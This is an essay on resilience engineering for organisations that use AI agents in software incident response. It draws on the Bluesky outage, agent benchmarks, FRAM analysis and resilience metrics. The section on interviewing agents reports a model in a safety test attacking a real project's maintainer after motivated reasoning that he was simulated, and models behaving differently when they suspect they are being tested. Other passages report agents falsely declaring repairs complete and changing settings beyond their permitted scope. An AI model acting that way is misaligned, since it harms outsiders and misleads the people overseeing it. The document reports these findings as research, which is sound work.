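In April 2026 the social network Bluesky had an outage that required improvisation. *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem* (Calabro, 2026) is an account by one of the engineers who fixed it. The trouble began over a weekend, and on Monday, April 6, the site was down intermittently for about half its users for about eight hours.

A new internal service had been requesting posts in batches of up to 20,000. The code that handled these requests looked up every post in a batch at once, because it lacked the limit on simultaneous lookups that all similar code had. Most lookups opened a new connection to a cache on the same machine, and each connection needs a port, a numbered slot that Linux keeps reserved for about a minute after the connection closes. Hochstein's commentary, *Thoughts on the Bluesky public incident write-up*, puts the usual supply at about 28,000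 ports. Two batches of 15,000 within the same minute would exhaust it.

The software logged every failed connection, and writing so many log entries slowed it down and used up memory until it crashed. When it restarted, the old connections still occupied the ports, so it failed again.

Calabro saw early on that the machines were running out of ports but could not tell why. Every kind of cache request was failing, so the errors did not show whether one kind was the cause. Network measurements showed data getting lost on the way from a cloud provider, and Bluesky wrongly blamed an outside company on its status page.

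On Monday the engineers found a way around the port shortage. Linux limits the number of ports for each address, but a machine has millions of addresses for connecting to itself. The engineers changed the code to pick one of about 16.5 million addresses at random for each new connection. Calabro called the fix "insane" but said it "did the job". The team found the real cause on Wednesday and then removed the workaround.

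An agent could probably do several parts of this now:

| Part of the repair | Could an agent do it? |
|---|---|
| Match bursts of errors to drops in traffic | Yes |
| Recognize that the machine has run out of ports | Probably, since the Linux manual documents the error |
| Find the missing limit in the code | Probably |
| Dismiss the network problem as a coincidence | Doubtful, given Palcuie's experience |
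| Invent the workaround | Possibly |
| Decide that an ugly fix is worth the risk | Only with the authority to do so |

An agent might have helped most with the missing limit. It could have listed the previous week's new services and read every piece of code they called, perhaps on Saturday. But Bluesky was not recording which service made which requests, so an agent would not have had that data.

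Google's gateway would have kept AI Operator from using the workaround even if the agent had generated it, because a fixed list of repairs is unlikely to include a change to the connection code. In Ashby's terms, the gateway makes the agent safer by reducing its effective variety. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent write unusual patches but require an engineer to approve them. Bluesky's problems had already lasted two days, so a ten-minute review would have added little delay.

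Researchers could easily test the comparison by rebuilding the fault in a copy of a similar system, giving an agent the evidence available on Saturday, and seeing how far it gets. They would need a model trained before Calabro published the answer.

### Results on simulated outages

The best-known tests of diagnosis use recorded data. In *ITBench* (2025), agents resolved 11.4% of site reliability scenarios. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) adapted the benchmark to score diagnosis alone. An agent scores zero if it misses any cause, and it loses points for naming false ones. The best score was 47% in May 2026, and in late November Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2%. On OpenRCA, which also uses recorded failures, LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists only Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9%. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models solve well under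 half of OpenRCA's cases.

Agents also have to fix a problem after finding its cause. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks that involved repairing live applications. A repair counted only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the fault, and the agent changed nothing outside its permitted scope. The best configuration, using GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 64.3% of attempts. That is a strong result for unscripted work but would be a poor record for an on-call engineer. The paper also cites a separate test on live databases, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems and the best automated system 17.9%.

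All of these tests present one incident at a time, but in practice several can happen at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults into a running system over an hour, with around six active at any time. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100. A simple set of fixed rules came second with 33.5, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. By contrast, Tian and colleagues report that leading agents repair up to 78.5% of failures in *SREGym* (2026), which presents them one at a time.

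The agents in *SRE-Marathon* behaved much as Woods would expect of units near saturation. As faults accumulated, one agent increased its reports from about 4 per turn to more than 35 but made barely any more repairs. The test was harsh, however. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, agents had less than two minutes per turn, and Tian and colleagues used cheaper models. They also didn't test a human team, which might have struggled too.

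Resilience engineers would most like to know how agents handle a kind of failure nobody has seen before, and the benchmarks only partly test this. Artificial Analysis and IBM wrote 19 new tasks and kept them private, which prevents models from memorizing the answers, but the tasks use familiar types of faults, such as failed software releases and exhausted connections. Because testers can only plant faults they have already imagined, a harder test would use real outages that happened after the model's training and surprised the engineers who dealt with them.

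### Do agents recognize their limits?

AI Operator's handover to an engineer works well if the agent detects that it is stuck, but an agent that is confidently wrong has nothing to trigger the handover.

*Incident-Arena* gives good evidence that agents often misjudge this. In tasks with several faults, they made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts and declared the work complete in 549 of those. Even when an agent took every step of the correct repair, it passed only 59% of the time. About half of these failures happened because the agent stopped before the service had recovered. In most of the others, it broke a safety condition, often by changing something it had already fixed. Across eight models, the highest reasoning setting raised the success rate by only 4.6 percentage points over the lowest, a difference that could be due to chance, and more than doubled the cost.

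Agents have some ability to notice when they are uncertain. When Claude drafts an incident report, Palcuie's team has it insert a "todo" wherever it is unsure, and an engineer resolves each one before the report becomes official. Palcuie finds this imperfect but useful. However, writing a report after an outage is easier than judging a repair during one, because the facts have stopped changing.

A company could test how well its agent predicts its own failures by having it estimate, before each repair, the chance that the repair will work. Of 100 repairs that the agent gives a 90% chance, about 90 should succeed. If only 60 do, the company should not rely on the agent to decide when to call an engineer. The company should also judge recovery by whether customers can use the service, not by the agent's report or a cleared alert.

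### Do copies fail together?

Hochstein's remedy for fixation is a second responder, and the cheapest one is another copy of the same agent. Suppose an agent misdiagnoses 20% of difficult outages. If three copies made their mistakes independently, all three would be wrong in 0.8% of these outages. But if half of each copy's mistakes came from misleading evidence that fools every copy, all three would be wrong in at least 10%.

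The evidence on how often copies share mistakes is indirect. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study of five models on OpenRCA, in which the main types of failure persisted from the weaker models to the stronger ones. But two models can make the same type of mistake on different outages, so this doesn't show that they fail on the same outages. Fu and colleagues found more variety, with the two GPT-6 models often running out of time and Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7 more often changing settings they were not allowed to touch. This suggests that a different model would be a better second responder than another copy, though the software around each model may explain some of the difference in how they failed.

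A company could measure this directly by running one model ten times and ten different models once each on the same outage, then comparing how often the wrong answers agree. It should include its own engineers in the comparison, since people who trained together also share assumptions.

### When the agent is down too

Palcuie's conference biography says he has the task of fixing "Claude without Claude when it goes down". Any company whose agent runs on Claude also loses that agent during such an outage, and a failure at a cloud provider could take down a company's service and its agent together.

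An agent's average availability can hide this risk. Suppose the agent is available 99% of the time, but a quarter of the company's outages have a cause that also disables the agent. The agent will then be unavailable for at least a quarter of the outages it is supposed to repair. These may well be the worst outages, because a fault that disables both systems is probably large.

The company can reduce the risk by keeping a second model on separate hardware, with its own access to the logs and repair tools. The backup would be no use if it needed the same login system as the failed service. To test the arrangement, the company could cut off the main agent during a practice outage, without warning the team, and see whether the backup or the engineers can still access and repair the service.

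## How can people learn from everyday work done by AI?

An engineer who has to take over from an AI agent during an outage needs to know how the agent works when nothing is wrong. So does anyone who sets limits on what it may do. They can't learn this from incident files, which, as Hollnagel complained, leave out the many jobs that went well. Resilience engineers have several ways of studying ordinary work, but they developed or borrowed all of them to study people.

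### How researchers study ordinary work

The most direct way to learn from everyday work is to watch it. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Texas and several airlines developed the *line operations safety audit*. A trained observer sits in the cockpit on a regular flight and notes what makes the flight difficult, what mistakes the crew makes and how they deal with both. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer writes down. Airlines can learn from these notes how often crews catch their own mistakes. They can't learn this from accident reports, because a flight on which the crew catches a mistake usually lands safely. But pilots probably fly more carefully than usual when an observer is present.

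Some researchers start from successes. At the 2025 workshop where Trierveiler and colleagues presented their plans for machine learning, Bram Couteaux contributed work on reducing unstable landing approaches by learning from stable ones.

In a *learning team*, a facilitator brings together a few of the people who do the job, usually for two meetings. In the first, they describe how the job really goes and what makes it hard. They wait until the second to suggest changes, because people tend to stop asking what happens once they start looking for solutions.

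Interviews can bring out knowledge that people don't realize they have. In the *critical decision method*, which Gary Klein and two colleagues published in 1989, an interviewer takes someone through one difficult event several times. The interviewer first gets the story, then the timeline, and then asks what the person saw, expected and considered at each decision. The last questions are about what the person would have done if some detail had been different. Klein's best-known subject was a fire lieutenant who pulled his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. He credited a sixth sense, but in the interview he recalled that the fire had not responded to water and that the room was hotter and quieter than he expected from a small kitchen fire. The main fire was in the basement beneath them.

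### A worked FRAM model

Observation and interviews produce many separate details, and someone has to work out how they affect one another. Resilience engineering has its own tool for this, the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), which Hollnagel described in a 2012 book. The analyst breaks a job into functions, which are things that people or machines do, and describes each one by six aspects.

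Suppose a company releases new software every day at 5:00. An AI agent writes a change, a test system tests it, an engineer reviews it and a release system publishes it. The engineer's review would look like this:

| Aspect | What it means | In the engineer's review |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The agent's change |
| Output | What the function produces | An approval or a refusal |
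| Precondition | What must be true before it can begin | The tests have passed |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The engineer's attention |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The company's review policy |
| Time | Any constraint on when it happens | The release at 5:00 |

Two functions are connected when the output of one is an aspect of the other. The agent's change is the input to both the tests and the review, and the test result is a precondition for the review.

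The analyst then asks how each output varies on ordinary days, for example by arriving late or being imprecise, and what this does to the functions that depend on it. Suppose a careful review takes 40 minutes:

| Kind of day | Agent finishes | Tests take | Time left for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3:30 | 20 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Slow agent | 4:00 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Slow tests | 3:30 | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
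| Both slow | 4:00 | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |

On the last kind of day, the engineer has to skim the change or miss the release, and will probably skim. Nothing has broken, but the agent and the tests were each half an hour slower than usual. Either delay alone would have done no harm. Hollnagel uses the term *functional resonance* for cases like this, where ordinary variations in several functions coincide and have an effect that none of them would have alone.

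If the agent and the tests are each slow on one day in five, independently of each other, both are slow on one day in 25. But a large change takes longer to write and test, so the delays will tend to coincide, and on the days when the change most needs a careful review. An investigator who started from a bad release might blame the engineer for skimming. Someone using the model might instead suggest a remedy such as letting the engineer move any change to the next day's release without having to justify it.

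Analysts who use FRAM usually describe variation in words rather than numbers, and the method does not estimate how likely a bad combination of variations is. The result also depends on which functions the analyst includes. Someone who left out the tests would conclude that the agent's delays were harmless. Analysts therefore need to build the model by watching the work and talking to the people who do it, because a model based on the manual would only describe work-as-imagined in more detail.

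### Three failures that engineers caught

In March 2017, about 20 engineers and researchers met in New York to discuss three software failures. SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, reported on the workshop in *Winter storm STELLA*. According to the report, engineers had contained each failure before it became an outage, so a count of outages would have included none of them.

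In one case, a company was setting up a single test server when its automation began installing a new version of Apache, the program that serves web pages, on several hundred machines. The new version failed to start, and the site slowed down as the machines updated in stages and fewer of them worked. A few machines that an inspection the day before would have listed as defective kept the site up, because their update process was broken and they were still running the old version.

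In another case, even simple commands on a company's main server took minutes to complete. The company had installed a program that recorded every command its engineers typed, partly to review incidents afterwards. The log it wrote to had become blocked further along. The program was therefore prolonging the incident, and every command the engineers typed to investigate slowed the server further. SNAFUcatchers call this a *strange loop*, in which a part of a system depends on the function it helps to provide. Strange loops complicated all three cases.

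The vulnerabilities had been there for weeks or months. The report calls such vulnerabilities *dark debt* because they lie in interactions between distant parts of a system and nobody can see them until something goes wrong. Every case surprised experts who worked on the system daily. One participant said their skill was in updating their model of the system quickly, not in having a good one. Colleagues who weren't involved helped by not interrupting and sometimes by standing ready for a second incident.

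A count of failures doesn't show how everyday work is done, and it is hard to interpret. *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) points out that a growing company should expect more incidents, since it has more users, features and engineers. If a company doubles its releases and its incidents rise from 20 to 30, the number of incidents per release has fallen by a quarter.

However, the workshop studied near-failures rather than ordinary days, and each company chose its own case. The report also claims that without constant work by engineers, many such platforms would stop within days and all would stop within a year. This estimate comes from people who do or study this work, and they give no data for it.

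### What changes when an agent does the work

An agent's log can record every command it ran and every result, in order. The companies at the workshop had to reconstruct the sequence of events from chat messages, system logs and interviews, and usually nobody had recorded what people said to each other in the room. With agent logs, an analyst could work out the timings for a FRAM model from thousands of runs. But the log leaves out whatever the agent never looked at, such as an email from a customer that would have changed its decision.

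A company can also save the state of an agent's work and rerun the job many times, whereas a nurse can't repeat a shift with the same patients and no memory of the first time. Restoring the agent's surroundings is harder, because the rerun needs stand-ins for the databases, websites and people the agent dealt with.

A learning team made up of copies of an agent would probably be of little use, because the copies share most of their assumptions. People who work with the agent would make better members. Engineers who approve its repairs and staff who take over its unfinished cases may notice habits that nobody thought to look for in the logs.

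### Asking an agent why it did something

Interviews are the hardest method to transfer to AI. In July 2026, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. It described the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, as a simulated character. An interviewer would have asked the model why it believed the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation to find out whether the belief mattered.

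They started from the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on shortly before the attack. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation where it couldn't harm anyone, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but the additions did not make it attack less often. With all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the seven models they compared showed a similar but smaller gap between answers and actions.

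In the reruns, an explicit prohibition stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks, while facts about the target stopped none. This is strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked because it misunderstood the situation and that clearer information would solve the problem. Investigators who had only interviewed it could have reached that conclusion.

One reason for the gap may be that asking a model about harm makes it think about harm. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The reasons models gave were also one-sided. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported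 the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue its task. They interpret this as "motivated reasoning" in favor of finishing the task, but say they know too little about the model's training to be sure.

People also give wrong reasons for what they do. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Almost all of them denied that its position had influenced them. SNAFUcatchers warn that experts are much better at solving problems than at describing how they do it, so researchers trace what experts did instead of simply asking them.

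With an agent, investigators can also test the explanation. Suppose an agent pays an unusual invoice and explains that it recognized the supplier's address. The company can remove the address and rerun the case 50 times. If the agent pays every time, the address is unlikely to have been the reason. Investigators can therefore test Klein's final question, about what the person would have done if a detail had been different, instead of relying on imagination. The agent's account is still useful for deciding which details to change.

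An AI may behave differently in a rerun if it suspects a test, just as a pilot may when aware of an observer. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much the models had improved. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the reruns because it was too aware of the simulation. A company that reruns ordinary invoices will probably have less trouble with this than researchers who stage attacks, but it should check by comparing the reruns with the original logs.

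### How Google records and grades responses

Google uses a tool called IRM Analyzer to study how people respond to incidents. It takes chat messages, incident notes and the commands engineers typed, and produces a timeline of what the responders did, which tools they used and which explanations they considered. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this timeline a "human trajectory". Google uses these trajectories to improve its playbooks and train its agents.

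Google sorts its records into three grades. Programs label the *bronze* records by rules of thumb, and human experts verify the *gold* ones. Programs also label the *silver* records, but Google calibrates them against the gold. The grades matter because wrong labels distort an agent's score. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect agent will appear to be right only 90% of the time.

Every night Google tests its agents on recent incidents. An AI judge compares each agent's reasoning and investigation with those of the experts. A fixed program checks the final repair, which counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expert-verified answer, including the program and version. A vague suggestion to undo a recent release scores nothing. This strictness is useful because an engineer can't carry out such a suggestion during an outage.

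The reconstruction comes close to what resilience engineers want, since it records abandoned ideas as well as the final repair. It also covers far more incidents than anyone could reconstruct by hand. But it begins only after something has gone wrong, and it probably misses anything the responders only said aloud.

The nightly tests mostly measure agreement with past answers. The exact-match check would fail an agent that found a better repair than the expert's and pass one that guessed the right repair, although the AI judge might criticize the reasoning behind the guess. Google also describes a case where the judge responded to a bad diagnosis by writing a critique and filing a bug with a plan for improving the agent, but it describes no similar step for a repair that went unusually well.

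Google could learn more from incidents where an agent's repair differed from the expert's answer but would still have worked. Suppose the two differ in 200 of 1,000 incidents, and a realistic simulation shows that the agent's repair would have worked in 50 of those. Some of the 50 will be lucky guesses, but others may be repairs no engineer had thought of. A small team could read all 50 in a week.

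### What successful runs have in common

AI researchers have begun to study successful runs, usually to build better agents. *AgentLens* (2026) examined how coding agents worked in 1,136 runs that passed their tests. It rated 20.2% as ideal and 69.1% as solid. The other 10.7% were "lucky passes", in which a weak process happened to produce a correct change. A company that looked only at results would treat all the runs as equally good examples, and might train its next agent on the lucky ones.

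*AgentLens* also identified efficient but unusual runs that would have looked weak if the researchers had judged them only by their similarity to known good solutions. Google's AI judge could make the same mistake when it compares an agent's investigation with an expert's.

It is easy to misread what successful runs share. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, for every agent it tested. This suggests stopping an agent that has been working for a long time. But according to *Failure as a Process* (2026), Mehtiyev and Assunção found in 9,374 runs that the relationship reverses once researchers take the difficulty of the task into account. Made-up figures show how this can happen:

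| Tasks | Successful runs | Average steps | Failed runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 100 hard | 20 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| All 200 | 110 | 27 | 90 | 46 |

Successful runs are longer than failed ones on both easy and hard tasks, but shorter overall because most successes are on easy tasks, which take fewer steps. A manager who stopped every run at 40 steps would lose all the successes on hard tasks.

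What agents do with their steps seems to matter more. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that gathering context and checking the result separated successful runs from failed ones. *DeployBench* (2026), which tested whether agents could get published research software to run, similarly found that agents in failed runs spent less time inspecting the environment and more time repeating installations that hadn't worked. An engineer watching a live agent could treat this pattern as a warning sign, although these studies can't show that making an agent inspect more would make it succeed.

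Other researchers have AI draw the lessons. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) has a model compare successful and failed runs step by step to find where they diverged. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) has separate instructions for cases in which every run succeeded. The model then looks for things the agents did that a naive agent might skip, and for unexpected behavior in the environment that all of them handled correctly, which is nearly the same as what a resilience engineer would look for in a hospital ward.

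*Trace2Skill* (2026) also has a model look for useful behavior in successful runs, but tells it to list common patterns first and merge rare behavior into the nearest broader pattern. This approach suits a short list of general advice and agrees with Hollnagel's preference for frequent events, but it could discard what an organization most needs to know about surprises. For example, a summary of a thousand emergency shifts might mention the shower rooms at Mackay Memorial only as "staff made good use of available space".

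### Who should write the incident report?

AI can also write incident reports. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, a blog post from June 2026, Hochstein argues that this would defeat much of the purpose of writing them. He is happy for AI to do the tedious work of gathering the data. But he thinks that people find out how poorly they understand an incident when they try to explain it in their own words, and they miss this step if AI writes the report. The AI may invent connections between systems or miss real ones, and a person who used it to save effort on writing is unlikely to put much effort into checking. It also won't talk to the people who were involved.

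Hochstein considers using AI to write incident reports more dangerous than using it to write code or repair outages. Bad code fails its tests and a bad diagnosis doesn't end the outage, but a bad report can look as convincing as a good one, and nothing obvious exposes it.

His claim about writing is plausible, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives it some indirect support, since the few programmers who let AI write everything learned little. But writing a report can teach only the people who write it. At the companies in the STELLA workshop, one or two people usually prepared the review, and anywhere from five to more than 50 attended the meeting. Anything most of the others learned came from the discussion. Few people opened the collected reports. An AI could read all the reports and point out that the same connection had caused trouble four times.

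AI can also review far more ordinary work than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that when the company widened its search for break-ins, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per transcript, one person working full time would have needed almost 400 years to review them. Someone still has to check such reviews, since Anthropic's earlier search had missed an incident. Anthropic was looking only for failures, but a company could use the same method to find runs in which a tool broke and the agent still finished the job properly.

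The two uses of AI are compatible. If AI picks out 20 interesting runs a week from thousands and collects the evidence for each, an engineer can choose one, rerun it with a few details changed and write the report. The company could rotate this job, so that over a year everyone on call has to explain in their own words how the agents work.

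## Can resilience be measured and deliberately built?

A company that pays to keep engineers in reserve and have them practice without AI will want to know whether this makes it more resilient. Vert and Sharpanskykh found a hidden consensus among researchers on what resilience means, but none on how to measure or improve it. In *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026) explain that part of the difficulty is that something has to fail before anyone can see how well a system responds. The existing measures are therefore indirect.

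### Hollnagel's questionnaire

Hollnagel's *Resilience Assessment Grid* is a questionnaire about the four potentials. Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, gives sample questions, which in simpler words include:

- *Respond:* How quickly can the organization respond, and how long can it keep going?
- *Monitor:* How does it know that its warning indicators are valid?
- *Learn:* Does it study successes as well as failures?
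- *Anticipate:* How many years ahead does it look?

People who know the work rate each answer on a scale from "excellent" to "missing", based on how the organization usually works rather than on its recent accidents. Each organization has to adapt the questions, so a company that depends on AI might add one about how long it could operate without its AI provider.

Chuang, Ou and colleagues, including Hollnagel, adapted the grid for emergency departments in *Measurement of resilience potential* (2020). Their version takes about two hours and has 38 questions, each rated on four levels. For example, a department that never checks the resources in its emergency plan gets a 1, and one that checks them regularly gets a 4. The team tried an earlier version with four staff at a Taiwanese hospital. For each potential, they plotted the ratings on a radar chart with one spoke per topic and expressed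 the enclosed area as a percentage of the maximum.

| Potential | Score | Lowest-rated topics |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | 86% | What the hospital learns from, and what the learning is meant to change (both 3) |
| Respond | 62% | Verifying that it is ready (1) |
| Anticipate | 56% | Strategy (1) |
| Monitor | 34% | Relevance of the indicators, and how often staff measure them (both 1) |

They combined the four scores the same way and got 33%, lower than any of them. The average would have been 59%. The area method multiplies neighboring scores, so a hospital with 50% on all four would get 25% overall. The result also depends on the order of the spokes. The hospital's seven monitoring ratings can give anything from 34% to 46%. In the order Chuang and colleagues list them, the ratings give 45%, not the published 34%.

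Adding up the ratings would not be much better. They are only ranks, so going from 1 to 2 may be a much bigger improvement than going from 3 to 4. The total also depends on how many questions each potential has. *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with 23 questions about responding and three about anticipating. In a simple total, responding would count almost eight times as much as anticipating. That might suit a fire brigade, but Hollnagel notes that a sales organization may need to anticipate just as much as it responds.

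An overall score can also hide a weakness. Scores of 100, 100, 100 and 0 have the same average as four scores of 75, but Hollnagel (2010) says in slides on the grid that an organization lacking any one of the four abilities is not resilient, even if it excels at the others. Chuang and colleagues themselves call the simplicity of a single score "a dangerous illusion". The individual ratings are more useful than an overall "33%" because they show this hospital what to improve. For example, it could start verifying its readiness next month.

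A more serious weakness is that respondents may be wrong about their own organization. Nuclear plant staff who tried the grid believed that written procedures could handle any anomaly, so Sakuda and Kitamura had to change the questionnaire, partly by asking about anomalies that could lead to a severe accident (*Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) for facilitating safety consciousness of nuclear power plant personnel*, 2019). If Woods is right that organizations overestimate what they can handle, the most overconfident ones may get the best scores.

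### Plotting how an organization stretches

David Woods and John Wreathall proposed a measure that depends less on opinion. They borrowed it from materials testing, where an engineer pulls on a metal bar and records how far it stretches under each load. In their version, the vertical axis shows demand and the horizontal axis shows how far the organization stretches to meet it. At first the organization stretches evenly, because its plans, staff and training are sufficient. Then gaps appear, and people fill them with extra work, borrowed resources and new tactics. If demand keeps growing, the organization eventually fails. *Fundamental*, a post on the software engineer John Allspaw's blog Kitchen Soap, quotes Woods and Wreathall's chapter at length.

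Suppose an on-call team records the hours it spends on incidents:

| Incidents in a week | Total hours | Hours per additional incident |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 14 | 58 | 7 |
| 16 | 90 | 16 |

The team spends three hours on each incident for up to ten incidents. Beyond that, it has to call in colleagues and brief them, and the time needed for each additional incident rises steeply. That rise is an early warning, but a manager who checks only whether the team resolved every incident would miss it and see four good weeks.

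To draw this curve, a company needs records from busy weeks and an accurate count of the hours worked. Allspaw warns that engineers' extra effort can stay largely invisible until they burn out. The curve also covers only one kind of demand, so a team's record on sixteen familiar incidents is weak evidence of how it would cope with a strange one. AI could make this problem worse. If an agent resolves every familiar incident, the team's hours will barely rise between 5 incidents and 50, but will jump when an incident comes up that the agent can't resolve.

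### Counting what is left

Woods would measure the risk of saturation by comparing remaining capacity for maneuver with expected demand. Nobody can yet measure that capacity as a whole, but an organization can count parts of it. *Resilient performance of emergency department*, a review of research on how emergency departments adapt, lists four resources they adjust: staff, supplies, space and the sequence of work.

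Time is often the easiest thing to check. Suppose a payment fault becomes serious after 40 minutes. If a second engineer needs 25 minutes to join and 20 more to understand the situation, help comes five minutes too late, no matter how many engineers are on call. According to an article in ACM Queue, coordinating can also overload people already busy responding. A company should therefore count helpers only once they can help, which may be well after they join.

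### Do programs to build resilience work?

There is little evidence, and most of it comes from health care. Safi and colleagues found 12 studies that used the grid. All 12 identified things to improve, but only two reported that anyone had made the improvements, and only one repeated the assessment. That study took place in a Canadian emergency department, which set up monthly meetings about the four potentials, adopted performance measures and wrote an action plan. None of the studies systematically measured the benefits.

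*Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed Safety-II tools more broadly and found 22 articles describing 16 tools. Seventeen were empirical, with mostly descriptive designs, and most relied on surveys and interviews with staff. In one British children's intensive care unit, for example, staff reported one another's excellent work, and 93% of those surveyed agreed that this could improve morale.

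Only a few studies measured anything more objective. Another children's unit used the same kind of report to praise staff for good antibiotic practice, and its use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5%. An acute medical unit studied why care had gone well in selected cases and tried to make those conditions more common, and its rate of cardiac arrests fell by more than half. The one study of Safety-II "huddles", short team meetings about what went well, found mostly no change in safety culture. Staff took for granted the problems they had solved and found it hard to learn from them.

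The fall in cardiac arrests is the most impressive result, but Birkeli and colleagues mention no comparison group, so other changes on the unit might explain it. The antibiotic result is odd support for Safety-II. Staff earned praise for meeting a "gold standard", so the result is evidence for positive feedback but not for letting people adjust their work. Neither study tested how staff cope with a surprise. Cooper's 2020 complaint about missing evidence is somewhat too strong, but it still largely holds for the claim that matters most to resilience engineers.

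### Engineers who help other teams

One well-described attempt to build resilience in software began without a formal program. Richard Cook and Beth Long studied it in *Building and revising adaptive capacity sharing for technical incident response* (2021). Cook and Allspaw retell the case with Long in *On adaptive capacity in incident response* (2021).

Each development team at the company had its own on-call engineer. This worked until a run of complex, overlapping incidents overwhelmed the engineers and contributed to burnout. Eight experienced engineers and engineering managers from different teams then organized their own rotation so that one of them was always available to help when an incident lasted too long or affected too many customers. The group met weekly to review what had happened.

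The reserve took up at most the equivalent of one full-time engineer across the whole company. An engineer from a team of five was on support duty one week in eight, which used at most 2.5% of that team's working time. In return, the group resolved some incidents faster, and the engineers who responded first were less anxious because they knew help would come. Other senior engineers no longer dropped their work whenever something serious broke.

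Two problems soon appeared. Engineers handling incidents called for help late or not at all, because they were absorbed in the problem or overconfident. A member of the group wrote a program that called the support engineer automatically once an incident reached a certain length or severity. Members also began to leave the group, so the others were on duty more often. With five members instead of eight, for example, each would serve every fifth week instead of every eighth. The company responded by training apprentices, offering financial incentives, counting the work toward promotion and limiting how long anyone served.

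This is one case, reported by advocates of the field, and Cook and Allspaw don't say how much faster the group resolved incidents. It is still good evidence that engineers can organize such a reserve and that it deteriorates without maintenance. Cook and Long limit their claim to companies whose incidents are frequent but not constant, last minutes to hours, and vary in severity.

In Cook's comparison with bone, the group's work was like setting a fracture, because it moved expertise the company already had to where it was needed. Only the apprenticeships added expertise. A company that has replaced most of its engineers with AI would find this arrangement hard to copy, because it would have few engineers left to lend. Automatic calls for help should be easier to copy. AI agents also tend to misjudge whether they have finished a repair, so calling for help after a set time is safer than waiting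 for the agent to ask.

### What an organization that depends on AI could track

| What to track | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides and rescues | Count the AI decisions that people reverse and the failed tasks they finish | The count falls if the AI improves, but also if people stop checking |
| Time to notice errors | Record when each error happened and when someone noticed it | Errors that nobody has noticed are missing |
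| Who can still do the task | Have people do it without AI, and record the date and result | Practice cases may be easier than a real failure |
| Spare capacity in a surge | Compare the urgent work with what staff could do without AI | The same staff may have other urgent work that day |

Overrides are the easiest measure to count but also the easiest to misread. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes a week and staff correct 40 of them. Six months later, they correct only 10. If the AI now makes 12 mistakes a week, staff still catch 83% of them, about the same share as before. If it still makes 50, they catch only 20%. The company can't tell which has happened without knowing how many mistakes the AI made, so it needs spot checks or planted errors, as it does in code review.

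Planted errors would also help with the second measure, because an average time to notice errors leaves out those not yet found, which may be the worst. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent the police a false tip, and until then that error would have been missing from any such average.

As an example of measuring spare capacity, suppose a bank's AI screens 5,000 transactions a day for fraud, 600 of them urgent, and staff could screen 400 by hand. If the AI fails, staff can cover two thirds of the urgent work. That share falls to one third if fraudsters notice the failure and the urgent cases double.

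Researchers have tested some of these measures more than others. The colonoscopy studies show that hospitals can measure unaided work on real patients, but they don't show this for surprise situations. Google's figures for how long incidents cause harm come close to the second measure. Treating overrides and surge capacity as signs of resilience is a proposal, as is Trierveiler and colleagues' plan to use machine learning to detect changes in everyday work. A company could start by checking whether these measures would have given any warning of its last few serious incidents.

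### When a measure becomes a target

People who know that a number affects their pay will find ways to improve the number. This is a common reading of Goodhart's law, and it is a strong objection to all of these measures. If a manager's bonus depends on keeping overrides low, staff will learn to leave the AI's mistakes alone. They will reverse decisions that didn't matter if the bonus depends on a high number of overrides. A team that has to pass an exercise without AI will schedule it for a quiet day and choose a familiar fault.

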